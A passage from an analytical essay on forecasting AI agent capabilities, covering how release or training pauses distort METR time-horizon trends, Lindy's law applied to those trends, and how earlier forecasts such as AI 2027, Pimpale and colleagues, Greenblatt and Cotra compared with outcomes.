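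Policy could cause larger delays. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists a "speed limit" among the principles that Amodei proposes for legislation. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown, and thinks the slowdown would have to last many years to make the risks very small. Under such an agreement, horizons could level off for years, and forecasters couldn't tell from the curve whether agents had reached a technical limit.

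Pausing releases has a different effect from pausing training. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Suppose every developer did this for six months while its internal models kept improving at the current rate. The best public horizon would stay at 40 hours, and after five months the test above would point to a stall. When releases resumed, the horizon would jump to about 127 hours, which would look like a sudden acceleration even though the pace of research had not changed.

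A training pause can mislead in the opposite direction. The public curve can keep rising for months after training stops, because developers may still be testing and releasing models they trained earlier. To tell these cases apart, analysts need to know when developers trained each model, or they need evaluators such as METR to test models before release.

If Anthropic alone paused releases, the frontier would depend on how quickly its competitors caught up. A chart of Anthropic's public models would go flat, but a chart of the best models from any company might barely change.

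### A rule for trends that nobody understands

If we don't know what will end a trend, Scott Alexander's post in Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law, which predicts that the trend will last about as long again as it already has. The reasoning treats today as a random moment in the trend's life. If a trend has lasted $a$ years, the chance that it continues for at least another $t$ years is then

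$$P = \frac{a}{a+t}$$

The chance that a trend which has lasted $a$ years will end within another $t$ years is 50% when $t$ equals $a$. Alexander dates the current trend from 2019, so in 2026 the median forecast was that it would last another seven years. The chance that it would end within two years was 2/9, or 22%.

The result depends heavily on what counts as the trend. Growth would have to continue at the current pace for about 20 months to reach year-long tasks. The table applies the rule from December 2026 to three possible starting points.

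| Trend | Start | Age | Chance of lasting 20 more months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth of the time horizon | February 2019 | 7.8 years | 82% |
| Faster growth, as dated by Epoch AI | October 2024 | 2.2 years | 56% |
| Further acceleration at Anthropic | October 2025 | 1.2 years | 41% |

The first trend is the oldest, but horizons doubled about every seven months for most of that time, so it is hard to justify using the trend's age to predict that a 3.6-month pace will last. The second and third rows are more relevant to that pace, and they suggest the 20-month forecast has close to a 50% chance of being right.

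The rule also doesn't predict the direction of the change. A trend can end because growth speeds up, as the seven-month trend did in 2024. The 44% chance that the faster growth since October 2024 will end within 20 months therefore includes both slowing and further acceleration.

The assumption that today is a random moment is doubtful too. People ask whether a trend is ending when something has already made them suspicious, such as GPT-5's result in August 2025. For any trend that does end, the rule predicts an end that is too early during the first half of the trend's life and too late during the second half. If the exponential growth that began in 2019 were to stop in 2027, Alexander's 2026 forecast would be about six years too long.

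Events have barely tested the rule so far. In February 2026, when Ge and colleagues placed the inflection point in the past, the rule gave about a 90% chance that exponential growth would continue until November. Growth did continue, but that outcome is also consistent with a forecast of 70% or 99%.

Alexander offers the rule only for cases of real ignorance, but forecasters have some relevant information, such as developers' spending plans. The rule is most useful for checking overconfident claims in either direction. Someone who is certain that the trend will end next year, or that it will last until 2032, needs evidence for a cause.

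### How earlier forecasts turned out

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified for January 2026. They fitted a straight line to the leading models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They then used a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% to convert ratings into benchmark scores. When they tested the method on 38 older models, predicting later releases from earlier ones, its typical error was 9.5 points, compared with 12.5 for a curve fitted directly to release dates.

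The paper makes separate forecasts for a simple harness and for the best public ones. The gap was large at the time, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scoring about 33% in the paper's own harness and 62.2% in the best public one. For January 2026, the paper forecasts 54% or 55% in a simple harness and 85% or 87% in the best (it gives both versions of each figure).

The leading score was 80.9%, four to six points below the forecast for the best harness. It passed 87% in April, three months later than forecast. The forecast for a simple harness was probably too low. In the fairly plain harness used in METR's merge-rate study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 32% of the 95 issues, close to its score in Pimpale and colleagues' harness. By September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached 66% in the METR harness. The method therefore overestimated how much a good harness would still help newer models. Pimpale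 and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative, but that was probably true only of the forecast for a simple harness.

The scenario *AI 2027* was too optimistic about the same benchmark. According to a commenter in tdo's thread, the leading score was about 64% when the scenario came out in April 2025, and it predicted 85% by the end of August. The actual score in August was 74.9%, so agents had made less than half of the predicted gain in log-odds. They passed 85% in April 2026, about eight months late.

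On other measures, the scenario's record is mixed. Mowshowitz puts the acceleration METR found at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. But Naam calculates that the scenario's 80% horizons are 111 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal tasks and 114 times as long as those on Google's. Tasks that no agent could complete may explain part of that gap. A single benchmark score is therefore a poor test of the whole scenario, because events can run ahead of it on some measures and behind it on others.

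Forecasts of METR's horizons have mostly been too low. In August 2025, Greenblatt expected them to double every 170 days, which implies a horizon of about 24 hours by November 2026, starting from GPT-5's horizon on the enlarged suite. In January 2026, Cotra also forecast 24 hours by the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra chose a higher figure because growth might have sped up.

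In March, after Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra revised the forecast to more than 100 hours. METR's suite had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. Faisal's figure of about a working week (40 hours) in late November is well above the January forecast but less than half of the March one. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months from there, they will be near 50 hours at the end of December. METR has changed its tasks since Cotra made these forecasts, so the comparison is approximate.

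| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by August 2025 | 74.9% | Too high |
| Pimpale and colleagues, best harness | 85% or 87% in January 2026 | 80.9% | Too high |
| Pimpale and colleagues, simple harness | 54% or 55% in January 2026 | about 66% by September 2025 | Too low |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | about 24 hours by November 2026 | about 40 hours | Too low |
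| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | about 40 hours in November | Too low |
| Cotra, March 2026 | over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | about 40 hours in November | Probably too high |

Whether the forecasts were too high or too low partly reflects when people made them. Both *AI 2027* and the upper forecast from Pimpale and colleagues came after rapid gains on SWE-bench Verified, just before the scores flattened. Greenblatt made his forecast after GPT-5's modest result, and horizons then grew faster. Cotra's March revision followed one unusually strong release.

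These errors show roughly how far off a new forecast could be. *AI 2027* predicted that agents would take five months to reach 85%, but they took a year. Cotra's January forecast allowed almost a year for horizons to reach 24 hours, but counting back from November at the current pace suggests they took about eight months. If the 20-month forecast for year-long tasks were wrong by the same proportions, agents would reach them between 13 months and four years after November 2026.
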